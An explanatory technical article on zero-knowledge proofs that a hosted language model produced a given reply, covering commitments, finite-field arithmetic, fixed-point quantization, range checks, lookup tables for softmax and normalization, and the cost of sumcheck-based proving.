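# Zero-knowledge proofs of large neural networks: proof cost, fixed-point arithmetic and the verification of floating-point computation

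## What a proof of inference states, and why it is made of whole numbers

A zero-knowledge proof of inference is a cryptographic proof that a particular neural network produced a particular output, and it keeps the network's weights secret. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training sets, and inference means running the trained network on an input. These proofs are part of zero-knowledge machine learning (zkML), which *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao et al., 2025) divides into proofs about training, testing and inference. Nearly all of these proofs work on whole numbers, but large language models use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds intermediate results. Most of the difficulties in this field come from that mismatch or from the computing resources needed to prove anything so large.

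Someone who uses a hosted language model sends a prompt and gets text back, but the text is weak evidence of how it was produced. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, lists what a provider could change without the user seeing it: a smaller model at busy hours, weights stored in 4 or 8 bits where the provider advertised 16, skipped layers, a truncated context, a reduced reasoning budget, or a cached answer to a similar earlier request. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, adds replies cut short and sampling with different randomness than the provider promised. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes the simplest commercial case, in which a provider bills for Llama-3.1-405B and serves Llama-3.1-70B. Parties other than the model's developer may also be responsible. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions routing services that swap models to save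 money and attackers who tamper with the text in transit.

Statistical tests give a client limited protection against model substitution. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers an auditor who sees only the returned texts and an endpoint that substitutes a cheaper model on a random fraction of requests. Substitution on a small fraction still saves money and is hard to detect because most replies are unaffected. The test must also avoid flagging differences among honest deployments of the same model; the paper allows a false-alarm rate of up to 10%. Song points out that stronger checks, such as rerunning the model or comparing fingerprints of its internal values, require the weights, the full context and the sampling seed, not all of which the client has. Trusted hardware requires trust in the chip vendor's keys and firmware. A client can check a cryptographic proof without having the weights or trusting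 a chip vendor.

### The statement

Solberg writes the claim as

y = F(W, x, r),

where x is the prompt, y the reply, W the weights and r a sampling seed. F stands for the entire procedure that leads from prompt to reply. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it computes a score for every token that could come next. A sampling rule then picks one, either the highest-scoring token (greedy decoding) or a random draw weighted by the scores. The seed r fixes those draws. Without it in the statement, a provider could generate many replies, keep the one it preferred and truthfully call it an output of the model.

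Who chooses r therefore matters. In Sable, the client sends a random number, and the seed is a hash of that number, the weight commitment, the prompt and the decoding settings. This leaves a small gap, because a server could refuse requests until a client's new number yields a favorable seed. Solberg suggests that clients count refusals. The statement must also include the stopping rule. Otherwise, a valid reply cut off at any point would also be valid, and the server could save money by truncating answers.

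The model generates one token at a time, but the prover can run the prompt and the finished reply through the network together and check that the rule picks each token of the reply. A prompt of P tokens and a reply of G tokens take P + G − 1 positions, because the last token is never an input to the model.

The equation relates numbers to numbers, so a proof of it does not show which machine did the work or when. In Song's formulation, the provider shows that it has a valid trace, a complete record of the intermediate values. A provider could answer with a model that needs less computation and produce such a trace afterwards, but the trace would have to lead to the reply already sent, and producing it takes at least as much computation as honest inference.

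### Commitment, soundness and zero knowledge

The prover, here the model provider, produces the proof, and the verifier checks it. The verifier may be the client, an auditor or anyone else.

Before serving requests, the provider publishes a commitment to W, a short value that binds it to one set of weights. A simple example is a cryptographic hash of the weight file, because nobody knows how to find two different files with the same hash. Anyone can recompute the commitment for an open-weight model from the published checkpoint. For a closed model, the commitment guarantees little more than that the provider uses the same weights for every reply. A company that commits to a smaller model than it advertises can still produce a valid proof for every reply, so showing that the committed weights belong to the advertised model requires evidence from outside the proof.

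A proof system for such statements should have these properties:

- **Completeness:** if the statement is true and the prover follows the protocol, the verifier accepts.
- **Soundness:** if the statement is false, the verifier accepts with negligible probability, whatever the prover does.
- **Zero knowledge:** the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement.

A proof is zero-knowledge if a simulator, a procedure that does not have the secret, can produce transcripts that look like real ones. A real transcript then cannot give the secret away, because the verifier could have produced one just like it alone.

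The proof must show that the prover actually holds weights that match the commitment and give this reply, whereas ordinary soundness only guarantees that such weights exist. A 256-bit commitment is far shorter than the weights, so a vast number of weight sets share each value, even though nobody can find two of them. For any reply, at least one of the matching sets almost certainly gives it. The stronger property is called knowledge soundness, and it means that one could in principle extract such weights from any prover that succeeds. Song also requires it, because the claim is about what the provider holds.

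Many systems published as zkML produce sound proofs that are quick to check but are not zero-knowledge. Sable is openly one of them. Each of its proofs reveals encoded weights at 153 random places in every column of the commitment, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would let a client recover every weight by linear algebra. A company that served a closed model this way would in effect be publishing it, so Sable is meant for models with open weights. FlashProve, which Anthropic announced in November 2026, does hide the weights. Hiding them takes extra computation, which should be taken into account when comparing how much work two systems require.

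### Finite fields

The prover first has to convert F from an ordinary program into an arithmetic circuit, a long list of additions and multiplications in a finite field. Peng and colleagues describe the usual division of the circuit's inputs, in which the prompt and reply are public, while the weights and everything else computed from them form the witness, which the prover keeps private.

A finite field, in the simplest case, consists of the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, with addition and multiplication modulo a prime p. For p = 7, 5 + 4 gives 2 and 3 × 5 gives 1. Every number except 0 has an inverse, so division works as well. Sable uses p = 2³¹ − 2²⁴ + 1, or 2,130,706,433, which fits in a 32-bit machine word.

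Proofs work in such a field because a nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots there, a fact that Katz's *ZK Proofs* states for any field. Two different polynomials of degree at most d can therefore agree at no more than d points. For example, the two sides of the false identity (X + 1)² = X² + 1 differ by 2X, which is zero only at X = 0, so a randomly chosen X in Sable's field exposes the error in all but one case out of two billion. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma extends this to several variables, where a nonzero polynomial of total degree d vanishes at a random point with probability at most d divided by the size of the field.

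To see what this has to do with neural networks, suppose the prover reports the n outputs of a layer. Subtract the correct outputs, and use the differences e₀, e₁, …, eₙ₋₁ as the coefficients of a polynomial

E(X) = e₀ + e₁X + … + eₙ₋₁Xⁿ⁻¹.

If every reported output is right, E is zero everywhere. If even one is wrong, however slightly, E is a nonzero polynomial and is zero at no more than n − 1 points, so evaluating it at one random point tests all n outputs at once. In Qwen2.5-32B, an open model whose inference Sable proves, a layer passes on 5,120 numbers per token, and a false list would pass the test with a probability of about one in 416,000. That is far too high for cryptography, so Sable draws its random points from a larger field built on top of the first, with about 2¹²⁴ elements, which lowers the probability to below 2⁻¹¹¹. A protocol called sumcheck lets the verifier run the test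 without computing the correct outputs. In practice, a hash of everything the prover has sent so far determines the random point, so the verifier doesn't have to be present to choose it, and the proof becomes a file that anyone can check later.

Finite fields also make it easy to hide a secret value, because adding a uniformly random field element to it gives a uniformly random result no matter what the secret was. The real numbers have no uniform distribution from which to draw such an element.

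Because the check is exact, an honest computation that is off by one unit in one place fails just as a fraudulent one does. Size also has no meaning in a field. Modulo 7, half of 3 is 5, because 2 × 5 = 10, which leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7. That answer is correct in the field but useless if the aim was to get 1.5, rounded. Comparing two numbers, rounding one or taking the larger of a pair therefore requires extra machinery, such as a proof that an input and its output appear as a pair in a fixed table.

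### Floating-point numbers and rounding

Models compute with floating-point numbers instead. A floating-point number is written in a base-2 version of scientific notation, as ±s × 2ᵉ, where e is the exponent and the significand s is at least 1 and less than 2. In bf16, a 16-bit format common in large models, one bit stores the sign, eight store the exponent and seven store the significand. Except for zero and a few special values, the leading digit of s is always 1 and doesn't need to be stored, so s has eight significant bits in total.

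With eight exponent bits, bf16 can represent numbers up to roughly 10³⁸, but its eight significant bits give only slightly more than two decimal digits of precision. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring bf16 numbers are 2⁻⁷ = 0.0078125 apart. The gap doubles at each power of two and reaches 2 between 256 and 512, so bf16 cannot represent 257. When an exact result falls between two neighbours, the standard rule is to round to the nearer one, or in a tie to the one whose last binary digit is 0.

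Rounding breaks a law of arithmetic that everyone takes for granted. Add 2⁻⁸ to 1. The exact sum lies halfway between 1 and the next number up, 1.0078125, and the tie goes to 1. Add 2⁻⁸ again and the same thing happens:

(1 + 2⁻⁸) + 2⁻⁸ = 1.

Now add the two small numbers first. Their sum is exactly 2⁻⁷, one full step, and

1 + (2⁻⁸ + 2⁻⁸) = 1.0078125.

The loss can accumulate. Starting from 1 and adding 2⁻⁸ to it 256 times gives 1, but adding the 256 small numbers together first gives 2. Matrix programs on GPUs usually keep their running sums in a wider 32-bit format, which reduces the discrepancy but doesn't remove it. Even with 64-bit numbers, the order of addition can matter. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, September 2025), Horace He added the same eight numbers, whose true sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results.

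### Why a served model is not a single function of its input

A forward pass of a language model consists mostly of long sums, so the order of addition matters throughout. Thinking Machines found that varying outputs mostly don't come from thousands of GPU threads adding their results in whatever order they finish, although this is a popular explanation. The forward pass of a typical model uses no such additions, and repeating a matrix product on the same data gives the same bits every time.

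The size of the batch varies because a server processes the requests of many users together. The kernel, the GPU program for a single operation, divides its work according to the batch size. When there are many rows, each core can compute whole sums by itself. If there are too few to keep every core busy, the kernel may split each long sum among several cores and add the partial results afterwards, which changes the order of addition. In one test, the first row of a matrix product differed depending on whether the GPU computed it alone or with 2,047 others. The reply to a prompt can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

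Tiny numerical differences can change the text a model generates. Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B 1,000 times to "Tell me about Richard Feynman", using greedy decoding, and got 80 different replies. The first 102 tokens were identical in all of them. At the 103rd, 992 replies gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Once one token differs, the model computes later tokens from different text, so the replies drift apart. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number of GPUs, their version and the batch size can also significantly change the responses.

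Solberg concludes that floating-point inference is not a function of its inputs in the sense a proof requires. This is true of ordinary serving, but it can be avoided. With kernels that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. In a separate test on a smaller model, a batch of requests took 42 seconds with such kernels and 26 with the default software. Even with these kernels, the result holds only for one type of GPU and one version of the software, so the definition of F would have to include both. A provider that accepted the slower speed could have a well-defined floating-point F, but would still have to prove that it had computed F correctly.

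Most systems avoid the problem by replacing the model with an integer version, whose numbers are multiples of a fixed step and whose sums are the same in any order. Solberg adds that the server must serve that integer version. Song objects that production servers run something else. If the served bf16 model and the integer model pick different tokens, an honest provider cannot prove the reply it sent, which is a failure of completeness.

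Proving an inference takes many times more computation than running it, because the prover has to account for every intermediate value. Rewriting the model in integers changes some of its outputs, so it is unclear whether the proof certifies the behaviour of the original model or of the integer version. Keeping the original floating-point arithmetic means expressing each shift, rounding and tie-break as additions and multiplications modulo p, whereas a GPU performs them all within a single instruction.

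## Turning a neural network into integer arithmetic

Most language models are transformers, which represent each token as a vector of several thousand numbers and pass it through a stack of layers. Nearly all the arithmetic in a layer is multiplication of these vectors by matrices of weights. The layer also applies a few non-linear functions between the multiplications. Softmax turns attention scores, which measure how relevant each earlier token is to the current one, into proportions that sum to 1. A normalization step rescales each vector to a standard size. An activation function such as SiLU or GeLU passes large positive values almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero.

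Sums and products are easy to carry over to a finite field once the numbers are integers. Rounding and non-linear functions are harder, and most of the work of designing an integer model goes into them. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh et al., 2026) handles every operator of GPT-2 and Gemma 3 mainly with the sumcheck protocol and table lookups. Most of the systems below also use these two tools.

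### One multiplication

A fixed-point number is an integer multiple of a fixed step. *Range-Arithmetic* (Rahimi and Khalaj, 2025) uses a step of 2⁻ˢ and stores the real number a′ as the field element a = 2ˢa′. With s = 8, the step is 1/256, and multiplying 1.37 by −0.82 goes as follows.

1. Multiply each number by 256 and round. 350.72 becomes 351, and −209.92 becomes −210.
2. Multiply the integers: 351 × (−210) = −73,710. This step is exact.
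3. Each factor carried a 256, so the product carries 256². Divide it by 256 and round: −287.93 becomes −288.
4. Read the result as −288/256 = −1.125.

The true product is −1.1234. Most of the error comes from rounding the inputs, since −73,710/65,536 is already −1.1247.

The third step, rescaling, prevents every further multiplication from adding eight bits to the result. Rahimi and Khalaj compare their scheme with an earlier one that skips the rounding and has to enlarge the field instead.

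A finite field has no negative numbers, so −210 becomes p − 210. The upper half of the field represents the negative integers, and sums and products are correct as long as the true result lies between −(p − 1)/2 and (p − 1)/2.

The step doesn't have to be a power of two. Quantization, the general name for replacing real values by integers of few bits and a scale, usually starts from the largest absolute value in a tensor (an array of weights or activations, which are the values a network computes along the way). Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, give the basic rule for b bits as

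s = max|X| / (2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1).

The rule rounds each x/s to an integer and clips values outside the range. Rescaling after a multiplication then means multiplying by an arbitrary real number. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) replaces that number with a nearby fraction C₁/C₂ of two 16-bit integers and computes round(C₁/C₂ · q_x · q_y), where q_x and q_y are the integers that represent the two factors. A power-of-two scale avoids the fraction because rescaling becomes a bit shift, but the step may be up to twice as large as necessary.

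Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of thousands of products like the one above, and integers can only be added if they have the same scale. Solberg therefore uses one scale for each token's activations and one for the weights of each output, so the scale never changes within a sum. Sable adds all the products exactly and rescales once, so even the longest such sum in Qwen2.5-32B, which has 27,648 terms, is rounded only once, after the addition.

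### Proving the rescaling

A field can check a multiplication directly, but it cannot check a rounded division. Instead, the prover commits to a quotient and a remainder, and the proof shows that

−73,710 + 128 = 256 × (−288) + 146

and that the remainder, 146, lies between 0 and 255. Adding 128, half the divisor, turns rounding down into rounding to the nearest integer. Over the integers, exactly one quotient and one remainder in that range satisfy the equation.

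The second condition is a range check. Without it, a dishonest provider could replace any intermediate value of the network with any other, because for every quotient the field contains a remainder that satisfies the equation. Suppose the provider claims a quotient of 1,000, which stands for about 3.9, instead of the correct −288. The equation then requires a remainder of −73,582 − 256,000 = −329,582. The field contains this number as p − 329,582, and the provider can commit to it like any other element.

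A range check can be done by showing that the remainder appears in a table of the integers from 0 to 255. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) uses a table from −128 to 127 for this divisor and omits the added 128, so the remainder in the example is 18. It also combines the rescaling with the activation function that follows, using the example of ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If the quotient can take 65,536 values, a single table from unscaled inputs to outputs would need 65,536 × 256 rows, or about 17 million. Two tables, one for the quotient and its ReLU and one for the remainder, need only 65,792 rows in total. Rahimi and Khalaj use a cryptographic range proof instead of tables.

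Checking the remainder still leaves a gap. In Sable's field, where p = 2,130,706,433, the prover could commit to a quotient of 8,322,784 and a remainder of 147. The remainder is in range, and

256 × 8,322,784 + 147 = p − 73,582,

which is the same field element as −73,582. The equation holds in the field, and the provider has turned −1.125 into about 32,511. In fact each of the 256 allowed remainders comes with a quotient that satisfies the equation modulo p, and only one of these is the true one. The proof therefore has to bound the quotient as well.

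### Wrap-around

The forged quotient passes because the right-hand side goes past p and starts again from 0. This wrap-around can affect any relation in the proof. Solberg prevents it by bounding the values in each relation so that the two sides, as ordinary integers, differ by less than p. If the sides are equal modulo p, their difference is a multiple of p, and the only multiple of p smaller than p in absolute value is 0, so the sides are also equal as integers. For a division by 256, Sable requires the quotient to lie between −2²² and 2²², or about ±4.2 million. This excludes the false quotients in the example, since the closest to zero are about 8.3 million away from it.

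These bounds determine how large the numbers in the network can be. Sable rounds the inputs of its matrix products to integers between −127 and 127, so each product is at most 16,129 in absolute value, which is below 2¹⁴. The sums have at most 2¹⁵ terms, so they stay below 2²⁹, while p is close to 2³¹. The rescaling relation needs some of the remaining range because its quotient times its divisor can reach 2³⁰.

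Attention produces larger sums. For each token, it multiplies the values of all earlier tokens by their softmax weights and adds the results. In Sable the weights go up to 1,024 and the values up to 127, so a sum over 2²⁰ positions, the longest context in its definition, could reach about 2³⁷. Solberg splits the sum into blocks of 4,096 positions, which keeps each block's sum below 2²⁹, then rounds the block sums and adds them. With a larger field, these roundings would be unnecessary, so the choice of p affects the integer model and can change its output.

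The need for a bound is easy to overlook. Sable's normalization step sometimes multiplies a sum of squares by a power of two before looking it up in a table. If the sum is 130,050 and the power is 2¹⁴, the product is p + 32,767, which equals 32,767 modulo p and is therefore a valid table input. An additional range check on the sum rules this out. During development, a randomized search found a similar gap elsewhere in Sable, where values exceeded p and wrapped around into the permitted range. Solberg added another bound and a regression test that tries the forged values.

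The alternative is to use a field so large that sums never come near p. Sun et al. and Qu et al. both use primes of about 255 bits, which come from the elliptic curves in their commitment schemes. Qu et al. quantize to 16 bits, and a sum of 3,072 products of such numbers, as in the widest layers of GPT-2, stays below 2⁴⁴, so the sums cannot wrap around in practice. The range checks are still needed, because every field has the inverses that make false quotients possible.

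Each operation in a large field takes more computation. A 255-bit element fills eight 32-bit machine words instead of one, and multiplying two such elements by the schoolbook method takes 64 word multiplications before the reduction modulo p. FlashProve uses a 64-bit prime, so each element fills two words.

Small fields also limit precision. The product of two signed 16-bit integers can reach 2³⁰, so the sum of just two such products can exceed a 31-bit prime. Yoon and colleagues point out that once values overflow, the prover has to represent each integer by several field elements, which makes the proof much larger. This is one reason Sable multiplies 8-bit numbers, while zkGPT, with its large field, can use 16-bit numbers.

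### Tables for the non-linear functions

No short formula of additions and multiplications gives an exponential or a square root rounded to the nearest integer. But if the input is an integer from a limited range, a table can list every input with its output. The prover then only has to show that its input and output are a pair in the table.

Sun and colleagues and Solberg both use a lookup argument based on fractions. Suppose the prover has looked up a₁, …, a_N, and the table contains the distinct values v. All the aᵢ belong to the table exactly when there are numbers m(v) for which

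Σᵢ 1/(X + aᵢ) = Σᵥ m(v)/(X + v).

For the list 3, 5, 3, the left-hand side is 2/(X + 3) + 1/(X + 5), so m(3) = 2 and m(5) = 1. If the prover adds a 4 to the list and the table does not contain 4, the left-hand side gains a term 1/(X + 4) that no term on the right-hand side can match. The verifier tests the identity at a random X. To look up an input x with its output y, the prover first combines them into the single number x + αy, where α is another random number.

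Wrap-around can break this argument too. If the prover looks up the forbidden 4 exactly p times, the terms add up to p/(X + 4), which is zero in the field, so the check misses the forgery. Making that many lookups is impractical in a 255-bit field, but a Sable proof for 16,384 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B contains about 700 billion lookups, more than 300 times p. Solberg splits them into groups of at most 2³⁰ and counts each group separately.

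The size of a table grows exponentially with the number of bits in the input, as Peng and colleagues note. A table for 16-bit inputs has 65,536 rows, and one for 24-bit inputs has nearly 17 million. Each non-linear function therefore needs its own way of keeping the input short.

**Softmax.** For attention scores z₁, …, zₙ, softmax gives the i-th token the weight exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Subtracting the same number from every score leaves the weights unchanged, because the common factor cancels. Sable subtracts the largest score, so the table only needs to cover exponentials of zero and negative numbers. The table has 2²³ rows, and its outputs are integers from 0 to 1,024. Any token whose weight is below 1/2,048 of the largest weight gets exactly 0.

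The prover must also show that it has subtracted the largest score. It proves that the number it subtracted is one of the scores. If another score were larger, the difference would have the wrong sign and, as a field element, would lie far outside the table. The lookups that compute the exponentials therefore also prove that no score is larger than the one subtracted, with no additional work per score.

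Sun and colleagues shrink the table by using exp(a + b) = exp(a) · exp(b). They split the input into several digits, look up each digit in its own small table, and multiply the results. With three 8-bit digits, a 24-bit input needs 768 rows. The highest digits hardly need a table, since any nonzero value there makes the exponential practically zero, and the lowest digits change the result so little that a constant 1 can replace their factor. To avoid a division, the prover chooses the number to subtract so that the weights in each row sum to 1, and the verifier checks that the sum falls within a tolerance. More than one choice of that number can pass the check, so the outputs can differ slightly. Solberg objects that neither zkLLM nor zkGPT fixes the integer function of the served model exactly. Sable's relations allow the prover only one valid output at each step.

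**Normalization.** Many recent models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root mean square, the square root of the average of its squared entries. The table gives 1/√u, where u is that average. In one such step of Qwen2.5-7B, Yoon and colleagues found that u ranged from 0 to 65,461 on sample text. Spread evenly over that range, the 65,536 rows of a 16-bit table are about 1 apart, and 66% of the inputs were so small that they rounded to the row for zero. The function is steepest near zero, so inputs that share this row can have very different correct outputs. For example, 1/√0.01 is 10 and 1/√0.4 is about 1.6, but the table gives the same answer for both. With 24-bit inputs, the rows are 0.0039 apart and none of the sampled inputs rounded to zero, but the table grows from 256 KiB to 64 MiB, which also affects proving time.

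This is why results for small models don't establish how wide a table has to be. *NanoZK* (2026) reports that 16-bit tables for softmax, GeLU or SiLU, and RMSNorm change perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, by less than 10⁻⁴. Its performance figures stop at GPT-2 scale. Yoon and colleagues found that 16-bit tables were also harmless in Qwen2.5-3B but made the predictions of several larger models useless, mainly because of the RMSNorm table.

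Solberg keeps the table short by spacing its rows differently. Sable writes the sum of squares as 2²ᴱ · δ plus a remainder, where δ lies between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁶. The inverse square root is then close to 2⁻ᴱ/√δ, so the table only has to cover δ, and a later shift applies the factor 2⁻ᴱ. The table has 49,152 rows and gives small and large sums of squares the same relative precision. This method represents one number per token in floating point, inside an otherwise fixed-point model. The prover must prove that the exponent is correct, but only once per vector of 5,120 entries. Sable handles the division in softmax the same way, with a table of reciprocals.

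Qu and colleagues prove square roots without a table of them. The prover supplies the rounded root y of x, and the proof checks

(2y − 1)² ≤ 4x ≤ (2y + 1)² − 1.

For x = 200 and y = 14, this becomes 729 ≤ 800 ≤ 840, which is true. For y = 15, the lower bound is 841, so the check fails. Checking a square root is much easier than computing one. A similar pair of inequalities verifies a rounded division.

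**Activation functions.** SiLU multiplies x by the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and GeLU is a similar curve. Sable looks up SiLU in a table of about 33,000 rows, which covers inputs from −2¹⁴ to 2¹⁴. Sun and colleagues compute the sigmoid with their softmax, because the first entry of the softmax of (x, 0) is the sigmoid of x. They approximate GeLU by x times the sigmoid of 1.702x. Qu and colleagues approximate GeLU by ReLU with a polynomial correction.

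Whoever writes the tables decides what function the network computes, so the verifier cannot accept tables from the prover. In Sable, a public digest binds the tables, shifts and scales just as the weight commitment binds the weights, and anyone can recompute the digest and the commitment for an open model. Most table entries come from 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, which might round a borderline case differently on another machine, so Solberg recomputes every entry close to a rounding boundary with 60 decimal digits of precision.

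### Requirements for proof-friendly quantization

Ordinary quantization aims to save memory and run faster. Yoon and colleagues set three requirements for quantization that has to serve a proof.

- **Efficiency.** Let |R| be the number of field operations and lookups needed to prove the original model, and |R_Q| the number for the integer model. The ratio Δ = |R_Q| / |R| should be well below 1.
- **Fidelity.** Choose a measure d of how far apart two outputs are, such as the distance between the predicted probabilities of the next token. The average of d(M(x), M_Q(x)) over typical prompts x, where M is the original model and M_Q the integer model, should stay below a chosen threshold.
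- **Static compilability.** All operations, constants and tables are the same for every input.

The first two conflict, and the aim is to make Δ as small as the fidelity threshold permits. In practice Δ is far below 1, because proving floating-point operations directly takes so much computation. The fidelity requirement applies to an average, so a scheme can meet it and still give a very different answer to a particular prompt.

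The third requirement is needed because the prover and the verifier have to agree on the relation before the prompt arrives. The rules for computing and checking intermediate values therefore can't depend on the prompt, although the values themselves can. This matters most for the choice of scales. The weights don't change, so their scales can be worked out in advance, but activations are different for every prompt.

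A static scale comes from calibration. Yoon and colleagues run the model on eight 512-token passages from Wikipedia, record the largest activation at each point in the network, and use the resulting scales for all later prompts. A dynamic scale comes from the values the current prompt produces. At 12 bits, dynamic scales gave better predictions than static ones in 17 of 18 combinations of model and test text. At 16 bits, the two hardly differed. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dynamic scaling, though, because the dynamic version also had a separate scale for each token, while the static version had one for the whole tensor.

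Dynamic scales are harder to prove because the prover has to show that it used the right scale for these values. Otherwise it could try several scales and keep the output it preferred. Solberg keeps the extra work small by allowing only powers of two. Each token's vector gets the smallest exponent e for which all entries, divided by 2ᵉ and rounded, lie between −127 and 127. For the entries 300, −40 and 5, that is e = 2, which gives 75, −10 and 1. The range checks on the results show that e is large enough. To show that it is the smallest, the prover points to one entry, here 300, that would not fit with e = 1. The rounding needs range checks for every entry anyway, so the dynamic scale adds only a few operations per vector.

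This arrangement still meets the third requirement as Yoon and colleagues define it. The exponent depends on the prompt, but the prover commits to it along with the other values, and the rule that determines it is the same for every prompt.

Sable nevertheless uses static scales for the queries and keys, the vectors whose products are the attention scores. The entries of the exponential table depend on the scale of the scores, so each additional scale would need another table of 2²³ rows. A single table serves every attention head (one of the parallel units that compute attention) in every layer, so the head with the widest range of scores determines the scale for all of them. The other heads have spare range to divide between their queries and keys. In most layers of the Qwen3 models, giving all of it to the keys left the keys with about 2 of their 8 bits. Solberg's conversion program now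 picks the division that minimizes rounding noise on the calibration text.

### Outliers

Static scales are hard to choose because a few activations are often far larger than the rest. Suppose most values at some point in a network lie between −3 and 3, but one occasionally reaches 100. An 8-bit scale that covers 100 has a step of 0.79, so everything between −0.39 and 0.39 rounds to zero. A scale that covers only 3 has a step of 0.024, but it clips the 100 to 3, and large activations often matter to the result.

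An outlier still reduces precision under a dynamic scale, but only for the token that contains it. If the vector with entries 300, −40 and 5 also contains 20,000, the exponent rises from 2 to 8, and the four entries become 1, 0, 0 and 78. This loses nearly all the information in the three small entries. A static scale wide enough for the outlier would be equally coarse for every token of every prompt.

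Solberg reduces the outliers before quantizing. The conversion program multiplies the vectors by a fixed random rotation and builds the reverse rotation into the weight matrices, so that in exact arithmetic the network computes the same function as before. A rotation preserves a vector's length, so it doesn't disturb RMSNorm, provided the program first moves RMSNorm's learned factors into the next weight matrix. The rotation spreads an outlier of 100 in one of 5,120 entries across all of them, as values with a typical magnitude of about 1.4. The method comes from earlier work on quantizing models for speed, and it adds no work for the prover because the rotation becomes part of the weights.

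Calibration can still miss inputs that produce unusually large or small values. Solberg's program sets the static scales from 1,024 tokens of technical English, taken from an early specification of Sable. For some tokens, the activations in the first position of a prompt are far larger than any in the calibration text. The first token can attend only to itself, so the program can test every case by running each token of the vocabulary in that position. This changed nothing for Qwen2.5-32B, but for Qwen3-32B the program had to make the step of the vectors that run from layer to layer four times coarser, from 1/1,024 to 1/256. Some rarely trained tokens produce vectors so small that the shifts after normalization leave their permitted range, and Solberg added special limits for them.

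Only the first position can be tested exhaustively. With a vocabulary of 152,064, two tokens already allow 23 billion combinations, so for longer prompts the scales are set from a sample, with a safety margin. When a prompt produces values beyond that margin, Sable clips some of them, and the integer model's definition includes this clipping. For other values, such as the input to the SiLU table, the definition gives no result, so an honest prover has to abort and the client gets no proof.

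## Where the cost of a proof comes from

Processing one token in Qwen2.5-32B takes about 32 billion multiplications by weights, and a prover needs little computation to show that they are all correct. It spends most of its time proving roundings and table lookups, which are a negligible part of ordinary inference.

### Matrix products

Let A be an m × d matrix with one row per token, and B a d × n matrix of weights. Computing C = AB takes mdn multiplications. A verifier can check C with a random test that needs far fewer operations than repeating them all.

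The test uses the multilinear extension of a matrix, a polynomial that gives the matrix entries at whole-number positions and mixes them everywhere else. For a 2 × 2 matrix M, with rows and columns numbered 0 and 1, it is

M̃(r, s) = (1 − r)(1 − s)M₀₀ + (1 − r)s M₀₁ + r(1 − s)M₁₀ + rs M₁₁.

So M̃(0, 1) is the entry M₀₁, while M̃(3, 2) is a weighted sum of all four entries. Larger matrices need one variable for each binary digit of the row and column numbers, so 4,096 rows take 12 variables.

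Mixing the rows of C gives the same result as mixing the rows of A first and then multiplying by B. The same goes for the columns of C and B. At any point, therefore,

C̃(r_x, r_y) = Σ_k Ã(r_x, k) · B̃(k, r_y).

This example applies the sumcheck protocol to the matrix product C = AB. A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), so C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

1. The verifier draws r_x = 3 and r_y = 2. (In Sable these would be random elements of a field with about 2¹²⁴ elements.) The prover claims that C̃(3, 2) = 121.
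2. The prover mixes the rows of A with the weights −2 and 3, which gives (7, 8), and the columns of B with the weights −1 and 2, which gives (7, 9). The sum is 7 × 7 + 8 × 9 = 121, as claimed.
3. The verifier has neither of these vectors. The prover sends it the polynomial g(K) = (7 + K)(7 + 2K) = 49 + 21K + 2K², whose values at 0 and 1 are the two products. The verifier checks that 49 + 72 = 121.
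4. The verifier draws a random K, say 5, and computes g(5) = 204. The prover now only has to show that Ã(3, 5) = 12 and B̃(5, 2) = 17, whose product is 204.

Suppose the prover had reported 51 instead of 50 in the last entry of C. Then C̃(3, 2) would be 127, but the true g doesn't add up to 127. The prover could send a different quadratic that does, but it would agree with the true one at at most two points, so the check at a random K would almost certainly fail.

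With an inner dimension of 5,120, k has 13 binary digits. The prover runs steps 3 and 4 once for each digit, halving the data each time. The chance that a false claim passes all 13 rounds is below 2⁻¹¹⁹. Most of the work is in step 2, where the prover reads every entry of A and B once, so the number of field operations is proportional to md + dn.

This saves nothing in the 2 × 2 case, but it saves a lot when the matrices are large. One of the larger matrices in Qwen2.5-32B turns vectors of 5,120 numbers into vectors of 27,648. Multiplying it by the matrix of vectors for 4,096 tokens takes 580 billion multiplications, while the two matrices together have 163 million entries, about 3,600 times fewer.

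The prover still has to compute C, because the rest of the network depends on it, but it can do so with ordinary integer arithmetic on the GPU. Solberg reports that recomputing all the intermediate values of a layer for 4,096 tokens takes about 42 milliseconds. In a profile of the same prover, each layer took about 1.6 seconds in total.

Some systems don't use sumcheck for matrix products. *NanoZK* writes a separate constraint for every multiplication. With 128 tokens and vectors of 256 numbers, the two matrix products inside attention need about 8.4 million constraints. The time to prove the attention part of a layer grew from 0.9 seconds at width 16 to 184 seconds at width 256. The paper mentions sumcheck as a possible improvement.

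### Roundings and commitments

With sumcheck, the prover also doesn't need to commit to C, since A and B determine it, but it does have to commit to each rounded value and show with lookups that the value is correct. The main operations in Sable need the following for each value they produce.

| Operation | Committed values | Lookups |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding a sum from a matrix product | 1 | 2 or 3 |
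| Rounding to 8 bits with a dynamic scale | 1 | 2 |
| Rounding to 8 bits with a static scale, with clipping | 3 | 2 |
| Rounding a sum and applying SiLU | 2 | 2 |
| Computing one attention weight from its score | 1 | 1 |

A range check of any width up to 24 bits takes one lookup, because Sable's table has a separate set of rows for each width.

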